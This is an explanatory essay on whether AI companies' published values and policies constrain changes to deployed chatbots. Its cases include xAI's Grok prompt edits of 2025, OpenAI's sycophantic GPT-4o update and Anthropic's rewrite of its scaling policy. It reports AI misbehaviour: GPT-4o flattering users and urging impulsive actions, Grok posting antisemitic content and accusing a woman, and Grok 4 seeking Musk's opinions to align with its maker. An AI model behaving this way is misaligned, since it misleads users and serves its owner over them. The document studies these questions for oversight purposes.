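# Whether AI companies' stated values and internal policies bind them, and how changes to deployed models are controlled

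## What AI companies promise and what they can change after release

Companies that build AI chatbots publish documents about how their products should behave, what users may do with them and how the companies will handle dangerous capabilities. The chatbots run on servers the companies control, so the companies can change them at any time, often without users noticing. Someone who asks ChatGPT the same question on Monday and on Friday may get answers from two different versions. It is unclear how far the published documents limit such changes.

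In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to people who had asked about other things. xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" and said that the resulting answers had "violated xAI's internal policies and core values", according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). Those policies did not prevent the change from reaching the public. How much force they had depends on which part of the chatbot somebody changed, what kind of document the policy was, and who could act on a breach.

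### The parts of a deployed system

A chatbot is built around a model, which consists of weights, the numbers learned in training. The company adds other parts to it. The system prompt gives the model standing instructions before each conversation. Filters, which engineers often call classifiers, are separate programs that screen what goes in and what comes out. Retrieval fetches web pages, files or memories of earlier chats, and tools let the model do things such as run code. Routing determines which of several models answers a given message. Another setting controls how much computing the model does before giving an answer. The model and all these additions make up the deployed system.

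Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, divide the system similarly and point out that current governance frameworks focus mainly on the model, while many changes happen in the layers around it. The times in the table are rough estimates based partly on incidents companies have described and partly on how such software works.

| Part | How fast a change can take effect | What a user can see |
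|---|---|---|
| Weights | Days or weeks of training and testing, then about a day to release or reverse | Sometimes a new version name, otherwise only a shift in behaviour |
| System prompt | Hours | Nothing directly, unless the company publishes the prompt or someone extracts it |
| Filters | Hours for a new threshold, longer for a newly trained filter | More or fewer refusals, with no sign of the cause |
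| Retrieval and tools | Hours to days, as with ordinary software | A missing feature is obvious; a change in what the model retrieves or keeps is not |
| Routing | Hours for a new rule, which then acts on each message | Often nothing, unless the user asks which model answered |
| Computing effort per answer | Hours | Quicker and sometimes weaker answers |

One incident allows a direct comparison between changing a model's weights and editing its system prompt. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company released a retrained version of GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and staff edited the system prompt late that night to reduce the sycophancy. On Monday the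 company began restoring the previous version of the model, which took around 24 hours. Prompt edits are useful in an emergency because they are fast, but their speed also makes them the easiest change to make badly or for one person to make alone.

A small edit to a prompt can affect the quality of a model's output. In April 2026 Anthropic added an instruction to Claude Code, its programming assistant, that set word limits on the model's replies. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality, but after users complained, engineers ran broader tests, one of which showed a 3% drop. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* dates the instruction to 16 April and its removal to 20 April. Anthropic had not retrained the model, and developers who used it through the API (the interface by which other companies' software calls a model) saw no change.

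Publishing system prompts helps, but the published versions may leave out much of the text. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis, 2026) examines 407 prompts from 62 vendors, most of them leaked or reconstructed. A simple classifier assigned about 58% of the words to tools and protocols and about 5% to safety policy, so the paper compares the prompts to configuration files. It also compares five of the prompts Anthropic publishes for its Claude models with leaked counterparts. The published versions averaged 3,080 words and the leaked ones 20,215. The leaks cannot be confirmed as genuine or complete, but in four of the five pairs the leaked file contained between 76% and 94% of the published text, measured in five-word runs, so they are hard to dismiss as inventions. If the leaks are roughly accurate, the published prompts include most of the passages on conduct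 but little of the text on tools and protocols.

For the other parts, users depend on what the company chooses to tell them. In September 2025, OpenAI was testing a router that moved sensitive or emotional messages to a different model. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that the switch applied to single messages and that ChatGPT would name the active model when asked (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). As The Decoder noted, a user who didn't think to ask would probably not know the model had changed.

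Changes to a model's computing effort are even harder to notice. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company shortened GPT-5.2's thinking time on two settings on 10 January 2026 because users seemed to prefer faster answers. It also shortened the "Extended" setting by accident, so people who had chosen longer reasoning got less of it until the company restored the setting 25 days later, on 4 February.

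A model can also change while its name stays the same. Companies often offer an alias, a lasting name that they can point to a different snapshot (a fixed version of the model) at any time. Abraham and Bucknall traced DeepSeek's alias "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases in nineteen months. They use the term "silent update" only for undisclosed changes that affect users.

### Five kinds of document

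xAI's statement invoked "internal policies" and "core values" in one breath, but these are very different things to break.

A values statement describes in general terms what a company cares about. For example, OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) opens with the belief that AI "should be fair, safe, and freely available". It is hard to name a change to ChatGPT that this statement would rule out.

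A behaviour specification is more definite. It describes how the company's models should act, often with worked examples, so a reader can compare a model's answer with the text. The current example is OpenAI's Model Spec, last updated on 18 August 2026. OpenAI says that the text is usually up to three months ahead of the models' behaviour, that the models in use "do not yet fully reflect" it, and that it covers the model rather than the whole product. A single answer that conflicts with the spec is therefore weak evidence of a broken promise.

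The Model Spec also contains commitments about the company's own conduct, and these matter more for change control. OpenAI pledges never to use system messages (its term for system-prompt instructions) to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT. The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) also commits the company to further transparency when it significantly adapts behaviour through system messages or because of local laws. Imperfect training doesn't excuse breaking either pledge, since both concern decisions made by people at OpenAI.

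Usage policies bind customers rather than the company. Anthropic's Acceptable Use Policy, for instance, governs what customers may do with Claude. A ban on using a chatbot for some purpose does not guarantee that the chatbot will refuse to help with it, though readers can easily mistake the ban for such a promise. Abraham and Bucknall examined nine companies and found that all their usage policies covered the service as a whole rather than a particular model version.

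An AI company's safety framework explains how the company assesses and limits severe risks, such as a model helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons. OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework. *Silent Revision* (2026) lists nine framework files that developers replaced without giving them a new version identifier. OpenAI's replacement altered only punctuation and similar details, while Meta's replacement changed part of the trigger for withholding a model from release, a change the study classed as material.

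Finally, companies have internal policies that they do not publish, covering who may edit the system prompt, who must approve the edit, and which test results can stop a launch. Outsiders tend to learn about these policies after something has gone wrong, as they did in the GPT-4o affair. In April 2025, the Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, and OpenAI staff used it when they tried out new models. But under the review process, as OpenAI later described it, the tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users, and no deployment test tracked sycophancy. The Model Spec's guidance on sycophancy therefore could not stop a release. OpenAI then said that it would treat problems of behaviour and personality as grounds for blocking a launch.

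### Three senses of "enforceable"

A promise can be enforceable in different senses. The company's systems may technically prevent a breach, as with two-person approval, where software puts no change into effect until a second authorised person has approved it. The company's managers may be able to discipline or dismiss whoever breaks the promise. Or an outside authority, such as a court or a regulator, may be able to act on the breach.

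xAI's rule that colleagues must review prompt changes seems to have been enforceable in only one of these senses in May 2025. It did not technically prevent the breach, because, by xAI's own account to the public, somebody got around the review. It was an internal procedure rather than a promise to users, which left outsiders little to hold the company to. What remained was discipline. Whether xAI used it is unclear: Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* noted that the company did not say what had happened to the personnel involved.

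### Unauthorised changes, authorised departures and faults

In xAI's statement, "unauthorized" means that somebody altered the deployed system without the approval that the company's own rules require, whatever the change contained. An employee who added a harmless joke to the system prompt without review would also have made an unauthorised change.

In an authorised departure, the right people approve a change and follow every internal step, but the change contradicts what the company has published. Suppose OpenAI's leadership approved a system prompt designed to slant ChatGPT's answers about an election. This would break the pledge on objectivity, even though no employee had broken a procedural rule. Access controls would not prevent it, nor would a two-person approval requirement if both people agreed to the change.

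Whether a company has kept to a statement about its models can depend on what "models" means. On 4 March 2026, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort in Claude Code from high to medium because the longer thinking sometimes made the program appear frozen. Its own tests had shown slightly lower intelligence at medium effort. The company told users through a message in the product, let them switch back, and reversed the default on 7 April after complaints. In the post explaining these changes, Anthropic also wrote, "We never intentionally degrade our models". That statement is consistent with the March change if "models" means the weights, but the change looks much closer to a departure from it if "models" means the deployed system that customers pay for, even though the change was announced and reversible.

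A fault can change a model's behaviour without anyone choosing the change. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes an example. From 5 August 2025, a routing error sent some requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer texts. The error affected about 0.8% of requests at first. A routine change to how traffic was distributed made it worse on 29 August, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16%. Anthropic began to deploy a fix on 4 September. No one had skipped an approval or decided that Sonnet 4 should give poorer answers, so discipline and stricter permissions would not have helped much, though better testing might have.

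The sycophantic GPT-4o is harder to classify. OpenAI approved the update but did not intend the sycophancy, so it looks like a fault. However, some expert testers had said beforehand that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and OpenAI launched it anyway because the user tests were positive. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) that the behaviour clearly went against OpenAI's stated approach. It is probably fairest to call it a fault that came with a warning. If OpenAI had kept the model in place after 27 April, when it knew about the sycophancy, the fault would have become an authorised departure.

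That judgement is possible only because OpenAI published an account of its decisions. Without one, outsiders would find it very hard to tell the categories apart. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) reports on a prompt that tests whether a chatbot will validate ethnonationalist pseudo-science. In October 2025, Grok 4 on the web scored between 10 and 92, with a mean of 33.2. Two weeks later, it scored between 70 and 75. Through the API, the mean was 24.8 both times. xAI had documented no new version. Musk reposted a message that cited sources inside xAI about an update to Grok's system prompts. The shift in the web scores is clear, but the repost is weak evidence of its cause. A person using the website could not find out whether somebody had acted alone, the company had approved the change, or it was an accident.

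## The Grok prompt changes of 2025 and xAI's response

People use Grok in a chat window or by tagging the @grok account under a post on X, Musk's social network. Changes to Grok's instructions publicly embarrassed xAI three times in 2025. The company blamed an employee in February, an unnamed person in May and old code in July.

### February 2025: protecting Musk and Trump

By 23 February, users had found an instruction in the system prompt of Grok 3, then xAI's newest model, to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". According to VentureBeat's *xAI's new Grok 3 model criticized for blocking sources*, a user who posts as Wyatt Walls published screenshots of it. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that others found the instruction by asking Grok who spread the most misinformation and having it show its reasoning.

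Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI who led its engineering, confirmed that the instruction was real. He wrote that an employee had added it without asking anyone, thinking it would help, and that this person had come from OpenAI and hadn't yet absorbed xAI's culture. He added that "Elon was not involved at any point". xAI removed the line after users pointed it out. Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, reports these statements but doesn't date the edit. Grok 3 had come out the week before, so the line can't have lasted much longer than a week in that model.

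The screenshots and xAI's confirmation establish what the instruction was. Babuschkin's word is the only evidence for the employee's role and Musk's lack of involvement. If his account is right, one person at xAI could change what Grok told users without anyone else's approval.

Babuschkin nevertheless thought the system was "working as it should", because xAI left its prompts open and users had caught the problem. That is a low standard, since the check came after release and depended on a user choosing to look. The openness also had limits. According to The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025), Grok's prompt included an instruction not to display it, which Babuschkin said was meant to keep the text from appearing in answers by accident.

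### May 2025: "white genocide"

At about 3:15 AM Pacific time on 14 May 2025, somebody edited the prompt of the Grok bot on X. People who asked it about HBO's name change or a baseball player's salary then got replies about violence against white South African farmers. New York Times reporter Aric Toler first documented the pattern, and CNBC and Gizmodo confirmed it independently, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025).

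Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, gave the bot a photo from a dog show and got a reply on the same topic. She told the Associated Press, in a report carried by Newsday (2025), that the near-identical answers had to be "hard-coded" and that a mistake was making them appear too often. She inferred this from outside xAI, but it fits the replies. If the edit had affected only questions about South Africa, it might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

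The replies continued for several hours on Wednesday, after which they stopped and someone deleted many of them. xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. Its explanation came late on Thursday, nearly two days after the edit. The change had "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic", the company wrote, in a statement that VentureBeat reproduced. It added: "Our existing code review process for prompt changes was circumvented in this incident." xAI restored the earlier prompt and made three promises:

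- It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, where the public could review and comment on every change.
- It would add checks so that employees couldn't modify the prompt without review.
- It would set up a team to watch for bad answers around the clock and respond when automated systems missed them.

xAI didn't name the editor, publish the text of the edit or announce any sanction. The wording of its statement strongly suggested an insider without plainly saying that an employee had done it, as Gizmodo's *Elon Musk's xAI says unauthorized modification made Grok spout white genocide conspiracy* pointed out. Several news reports wrote "employee" anyway. They were probably right, since the promised checks concern employees, but this is an inference. Grok gave the social scientist Zeynep Tufekci what it presented as the text of the altered prompt. Platformer warned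 against relying on this, because chatbots make things up.

xAI also left out how the person got around the review. A colleague might have approved the edit without reading it, an administrator might have had the power to skip approval, or someone might have used another person's account. Each would need a different repair, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the promised checks addressed the actual weakness.

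### July 2025: two changes in one week

Two changes to Grok's instructions preceded its antisemitic posts of 8 July. The first was deliberate and public. On Friday 4 July, Musk wrote that xAI had "improved @Grok significantly". By Czopek's account, xAI updated Grok's published prompt over the weekend, telling it to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims, as long as it could substantiate them. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025), however, reports that Lucas Hansen, co-founder of the AI education nonprofit CivAI, dated the edit to Monday 7 July.

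The second change went live at about 11 PM Pacific time that Monday. xAI described it as an update to "an upstream code path", presumably software that helps assemble Grok's instructions before they reach the model. xAI said the update accidentally restored old instructions that engineers no longer intended to use. It stayed live for 16 hours, until xAI temporarily disabled the bot on X.

In public posts on Tuesday 8 July, Grok praised Hitler, adopted the name "MechaHitler" and suggested that people with Jewish surnames repeatedly appeared in extreme left-wing activism. Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that in another public thread, Grok claimed to identify a woman in a screenshot and accused her of celebrating the deaths of white children in the Texas floods.

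Musk first said, on 9 July, that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". xAI gave a fuller account late on 11 July, with an apology. Its engineers had run ablations, experiments that remove parts of a system to find which one causes a problem, and had traced the behaviour to three instructions: that Grok was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", that it should reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and that it should reply like a human and stay engaging. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), xAI said these instructions made Grok play along with whatever was already in a thread, including hate speech.

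Musk's explanation and xAI's are compatible, since a bot instructed to match its users' tone is easy to manipulate. But Musk put more of the blame on users who manipulated the bot, while xAI blamed its own instructions.

It is less clear how much the first change contributed. Alex Mahadevan, who works on AI at the Poynter Institute, told Czopek that a single sentence in a prompt can fundamentally change a chatbot's answers, and that asking for politically incorrect posts will produce large numbers of them. The timing gives some support to xAI's account, because the worst replies followed the Monday-night update. However, the two changes came at most a few days apart, both pushed Grok towards giving offence, and only xAI had what was needed to separate their effects.

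If xAI's account is correct, the July episode was an error. The company did not report that anyone had bypassed a review, and it did not name who wrote or approved the update.

### The record of the three promises

Within two months, xAI's promise to publish its prompts had failed in an important case. Willison pointed out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that the line about offending "politically correct" people does not appear anywhere in the history of xAI's published prompts. Either the public GitHub repository didn't cover the code that supplied the old instructions, or xAI had failed to post them. In either case, the public could not have reviewed the line. xAI was updating the repository by hand, and Willison recommended that it publish each prompt automatically on deployment.

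xAI did publish other changes that month. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026), a study of what users think about system prompts, reproduces a line added on 12 July that told Grok to rely on its own analysis and not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. Many competitors published less. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) compared eight AI developers and credited only Anthropic and xAI with sharing the system prompts of their leading models.

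By 2026 the repository had probably fallen behind the prompts xAI was using. SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, a page on a site that tracks public code, put the last update six months earlier in a copy from 31 May 2026, or around the end of November 2025. In April 2026, *System Prompts Leaks*, an outside collection of prompts, already listed one for Grok 4.2, which it called xAI's latest. xAI may have kept using the November text unchanged for half a year, but this would be out of character for a company that rewrote its prompt several times in July 2025 alone. The repository was still public in August 2026 on the GitHub page of the company, by then called SpaceXAI. The listing doesn't date the latest change, so the company may have resumed updates over the summer.

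The published prompts covered many Grok versions and features, but probably not all. The Future of Life Institute's November 2025 list includes prompts for Grok 3, Grok 4, the bot on X and a feature that explains posts, as well as text that xAI adds to requests from outside developers. The list has no separate entry for Grok 4 Heavy, then sold on a $300-a-month plan. In July 2025 a user reported that Heavy refused to show its prompt. Willison first took this for a deliberate block, then added that it might be a display bug, and that another user's screenshot of what looked like Heavy's prompt might have shown the ordinary Grok 4 prompt, found through a search. He concluded that nobody outside xAI could tell.

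Outsiders also cannot confirm that Grok runs on the published prompts. They can ask Grok for its instructions and compare the reply with the files on GitHub, which is roughly how users caught the February edit, but if a passage is missing, Grok may simply have left it out. Even if the prompts match, xAI may have changed another part of the system. In tests in April 2025, Grok no longer named Musk and Trump as major sources of disinformation, although xAI said the prompt hadn't changed. The Decoder suspected retraining or some other adjustment and called for more transparency about such controls. Babuschkin replied, "Good point". The cause of that change remains unknown, as does the cause of the shift in Grok's web answers that *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* measured in autumn 2025.

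xAI made the publication promise to its users, so US deception law might apply to it, whereas the extra checks on employees are an internal matter and harder to judge. The July episode doesn't show that they failed, since xAI never claimed that anyone had skipped a review. It may show that they were too narrow. xAI had promised that employees couldn't modify "the prompt" without review, but in July the instructions changed through an update to other software. A reviewer looking only at edits to the prompt file might never have seen the old lines come back. xAI has not said what the new checks were, whether they were in place by July, or whether they covered that update.

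The monitoring team was supposed to let xAI "respond faster if all other measures fail". In July, the company said it had noticed the bad replies on the morning of the 8th and immediately begun investigating. The 16 hours ended at about 3 PM Pacific time. If "morning" also meant Pacific time, Grok kept posting for at least three hours after xAI knew something was wrong. Perhaps the team saw the posts but had no authority to switch off the bot, or xAI had not finished hiring the team. The response was not visibly faster than in May, when the replies stopped within hours. Later in July, according to Willison, xAI said it was "actively monitoring" the newly released Grok 4, but that is little indication of whether anyone was on duty at night.

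### Changes that the owner wanted

xAI made all three promises in response to somebody acting without its approval. But some of the most consequential changes to Grok in 2025 followed public complaints by Musk.

In June, a user on X objected to Grok's statement that right-wing violence in America "tends to be more deadly". Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and promised to fix it. When another user asked Grok about the greatest threat to Western civilisation, its answer was misinformation and disinformation. Musk said he would "fix that by morning", and the answer to the same question changed to low fertility rates, a frequent concern of his (WUSF, 2025).

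New York Times reporters tested whether the prompt changes had caused shifts like these. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*, they put 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, to Grok through its API under the system prompts xAI had used since May. Under the 16 May prompt, Grok declined to say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, citing a lack of "neutral statistics". Under the 6 July prompt, it answered that data associated the left with more violent incidents. By the 11 July prompt, answers to more than half the questions had moved to the right. But answers to about a third, mostly on social issues, had moved to the left, according to the summary in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025).

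The reporters varied the prompt and kept the questions the same, so their test is good evidence that the prompts changed the politics of Grok's answers. A version of Grok that xAI sold to businesses, which lacked these instructions, gave more neutral answers. The test is weaker evidence of what people on X saw, because an API call may not reproduce the rest of the deployed system. If the reporters took the old prompts from GitHub, they would also have missed the deprecated instructions that were live on 8 July.

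The experiment cannot show who ordered the edits. On 8 July, Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote that it was unclear whether Musk was driving the changes. Four days later, Musk posted that he had "spent several hours trying to solve this with the system prompt", referring to the difficulty of avoiding both "woke" answers and "mechahitler", as quoted in Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* (2025). If he meant this literally, he was working on the instructions himself. It's reasonable to conclude that he directed or at least endorsed the July changes, though not that he wrote any particular line.

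There is no comparable evidence for February or May. The February edit protected Musk and the May edit echoed his views on South Africa, so many people suspected him. But an employee hoping to please Musk would also have had reason to make them.

The February and July instructions were similar. The February one told Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk and Trump of spreading misinformation, and the July one told it to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased. The July instruction was much broader, since it could affect answers on almost any political subject. xAI removed the February line, calling it "obviously not in line with our values", but Musk advertised the July update. xAI seems to have treated the two differently because of who wanted each change. It withdrew the permission to be "politically incorrect" after Grok's antisemitic posts, but restored it on 15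 July, days after apologising for them.

A review rule for employees therefore does little to limit Musk. He owned the company, so he could approve an edit himself or tell the reviewer to approve it. A rule about what the prompt may contain could limit him, and xAI's May statement suggests that it may have had one. xAI said that the edit broke its policies by directing Grok to give "a specific response on a political topic", which sounds like something nobody at the company may do. But xAI didn't publish the policy, and a ban on specific responses would not obviously cover a general instruction to distrust the media. Even if it did, no one outside xAI had a role in applying it to Musk.

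When users asked Grok 4 for its opinion, the model sometimes searched for Musk's posts on the subject. According to xAI, as reported in The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025), nobody had instructed it to do this. It had reasoned that a model built by xAI should align itself with the company. The line xAI added to the system prompt on 12 July was meant to stop these searches, but xAI could remove it as easily as it had added it.

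The main obstacle for Musk seems to have been the model. In a post on 12 July he complained of "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level", meaning the model underneath the prompt, and he expected the next one to be much better. Of the three promises, publishing the prompts did the most to expose changes that he supported, because reporters could read the July prompt within days and connect it to his complaints. But that promise covered only prompts, so the repository would not show whether xAI had trained the same slant into the weights of a later model.

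## How to read a published commitment for what it binds the company to do

Outsiders could not tell whether xAI's promise to review prompt changes covered the software update that altered Grok's instructions in July 2025. A careful reader can often find gaps like this in a commitment's wording before anything goes wrong, and the following six questions help.

1. Whom does it bind? A sentence about what a model or the industry should do may bind nobody at the company. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's safety framework, sets out Anthropic's own plans in one column and recommendations for the whole industry in the next. The recommendations include controls that would stop even a chief executive from getting round the rules on using the most capable models. Anthropic writes that it cannot commit to the recommendations unilaterally.
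2. Is the verb "will" or "aim to"? Anthropic "will publish" a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, but it "will aim to minimize" the passages it removes. In OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company writes that its safety decisions "may be reviewed" with an internal advisory group, which permits a review without requiring one.
3. What event triggers the duty? Some duties begin when a model reaches a certain capability, and then it matters who decides that it has. An ambiguous trigger lay behind the 2026 dispute over whether OpenAI had followed its own framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model.
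4. Could an outsider tell that the company had broken it? Anyone with a calendar can notice a missing report. It is much harder to check whether a company had "a strong argument" that its model was safe. Promises about a model's behaviour are easier to test: Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *SpecEval*, found that models from three companies met their developers' guidelines in 64% to 82% of cases, with the same models as judges.
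5. Who may amend or waive it, and with what notice? The power to interpret a rule can amount to a power to waive it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application".
6. What follows a breach? Anthropic promises to investigate reports that staff have broken its policy and to correct what it finds. If a report proves true and involves a material safety risk, Anthropic must tell its board, and it "may" tell the public.

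### Five current texts

The table applies these questions to five texts. The three from OpenAI are its statement of core values, which expresses a belief in fair, safe and freely available AI, the Model Spec's pledge not to slant OpenAI's own products through system messages, and the clause in the *Preparedness Framework* (2025) on rivals that release dangerous models. The two from Anthropic are its constitution, which describes the character and conduct the company wants Claude to have, and the provision in its policy on what happens if Anthropic is ahead of its competitors.

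| | OpenAI's values statement | Model Spec: objectivity pledge | Anthropic's constitution | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework: clause on rivals | Anthropic's scaling policy: delay when in the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 2026 | 18 August 2026 | January 2026 | 15 April 2025 (version 2) | 8 July 2026 (version 3.4) |
| Whom it binds | Nobody in particular | OpenAI | Mostly describes Claude | OpenAI | Anthropic |
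| Verb | "Should" | An outright ban | Mostly "want" and "should" | An option to adjust, with conditions | "Will" |
| Trigger | None | None; always applies | None; always applies | A rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards | Anthropic has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one |
| Could an outsider tell? | No | Only with the system prompt and evidence of intent | Partly, by testing many answers | Partly; OpenAI itself assesses the overall risk | Partly, through published risk reports |
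| Who may amend it | OpenAI | OpenAI, in a new edition | Anthropic | OpenAI | Anthropic's board, with publication no later than the day the change takes effect |
| After a breach | No penalty in the text | No penalty in the text | No penalty in the text | No penalty in the clause | Internal investigation and correction |

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework may soon be out of date. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the framework in August 2026, after its model Astra came close to the framework's critical threshold for cyberattacks.

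It also matters which document contains a promise, because a regulator may find it harder to act on one that appears only in a company's voluntary framework. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices met new legal requirements (OpenAI, 2026). It described its Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic also keeps a separate document for legal compliance.

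### Amendment as a way out

A company that finds a promise inconvenient can break it or change it. Changing it is lawful unless a contract or statute prohibits the change. Once the new text takes effect, the company can act contrary to the old text without breaking its promise.

Companies sometimes change a commitment after breaching it. The first version of Anthropic's policy required tests of its models every three months. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished its latest round three days late, and its new policy extended the interval to six months. Anthropic's argument that the shorter interval had led to rushed tests is believable, but the company that missed the deadline also decided that it was unwise and set the new one.

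An amendment can also remove a whole subject from a commitment. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) describes the April 2025 version as having "a sharper focus on the specific risks that matter most". Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported the same revision in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, under the headline that OpenAI no longer saw mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. Both descriptions can be accurate, but anyone who had relied on the earlier framework to restrain models that were good at manipulation could no longer do so.

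Smaller changes are easier to miss. In May 2025 Anthropic first activated ASL-3, safeguards meant mainly for models that could help people make chemical or biological weapons. It also amended a footnote that month so that ASL-3 security no longer had to protect against "sophisticated insiders", meaning people who have, or can request, access to the systems that process model weights. Anthropic reasoned that criminals were more likely to trick a model into helping them than to steal it, and that few employees could steal it. Although the standard was about theft, these insiders are also among the people best placed to alter a model.

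Changing a definition can change when a duty applies. Some of Anthropic's current promises apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those able to automate AI research to a specified degree. Anthropic revised this threshold in April 2026 and again in July. Under the July text, Anthropic would not treat the threshold as crossed if AI tools were making progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise be, but the overall pace was steady or slowing. Anthropic said it wanted to capture the start of runaway acceleration, but the revision also affects when it has to delay a model.

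Anthropic keeps a changelog for its *Responsible Scaling Policy* and publishes old versions, many with the changes marked. This is better than replacing a file without a new version identifier, as some developers have done. But a changelog doesn't give outsiders time to object. Version 2.2 (2025) required Anthropic to publish amendments before they took effect, while the current version allows it to publish them on the same day.

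### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic made the most important amendment so far on 24 February 2026, when it replaced the policy with version 3.0. The old policy publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risks below acceptable levels.

Version 2.2 set out what would happen if a model needed ASL-3 safeguards and Anthropic could not provide them immediately. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve temporary measures that gave the same level of assurance. If no such measures would work, Anthropic would replace the model with a weaker one, or delete the weights if the problem was security. It would also pause training any model at least as capable until the security standard was in place.

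These duties applied regardless of what competitors did, with one exception in a footnote. If another developer passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, and this posed a serious risk to the world, Anthropic might lower its own requirements. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and put serious effort into persuading the US government to act.

Under the current text, Anthropic promises to delay development and deployment in two situations. The first is when it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow. It must then delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when there is strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is close to having one, can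 make a strong argument for safety. Anthropic must then match or exceed their protections, and delay until it does.

Neither situation covers a close race in which at least one competitor has weak safeguards, or safeguards that Anthropic cannot assess. That seems the most likely case, and the policy does not require Anthropic to delay in it, however high the risk. Anthropic would still have to explain its decision in a risk report. If it justified the decision largely by the danger that competitors were creating anyway, the report would need approval from its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that helps choose the board.

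Anthropic has kept some of its old protections, including its promise to maintain or improve its ASL-3 safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. In April 2026 it also clarified that it remains free to pause in any circumstances. That clarification only describes what Anthropic may do, which was never really in doubt.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite. First, its capability thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. More powerful models were available before longer laboratory studies ended. Second, governments had moved slowly and political opinion in the US had turned against regulation. Third, a single company might be unable to meet the requirements at higher capability levels. Anthropic cited a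 report by the research organisation RAND that described its strictest security standard for model weights as "currently not possible".

These reasons rested on an argument about competition. Anthropic wrote that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic chose to change the policy openly before reaching the higher levels. It could instead have written easy requirements for those levels and claimed to have met them, but it said this would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

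That candour deserves some credit, but the argument from competition is weaker than it looks. Anthropic admitted that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen", and a footnote in the old policy already covered reckless competitors. The better argument is that one company might be unable to meet the requirements on its own, in which case the old pledge could have forced Anthropic to stop indefinitely. People who think it too dangerous to build such models without the safeguards would not count this as an objection, because they see stopping as the purpose of the pledge.

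Critics also question the assumption that Anthropic has to stay near the front. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI as thezvi, argues that Anthropic encourages other companies to race by racing itself. Anthropic hopes its example also encourages them to adopt better safeguards, but Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate", so he thinks this is a poor trade. He was responding to a later essay by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, but the objection also applies to the February rewrite, because Anthropic cannot treat its competitors' speed simply as a fact it must adapt to if its own progress makes them move faster.

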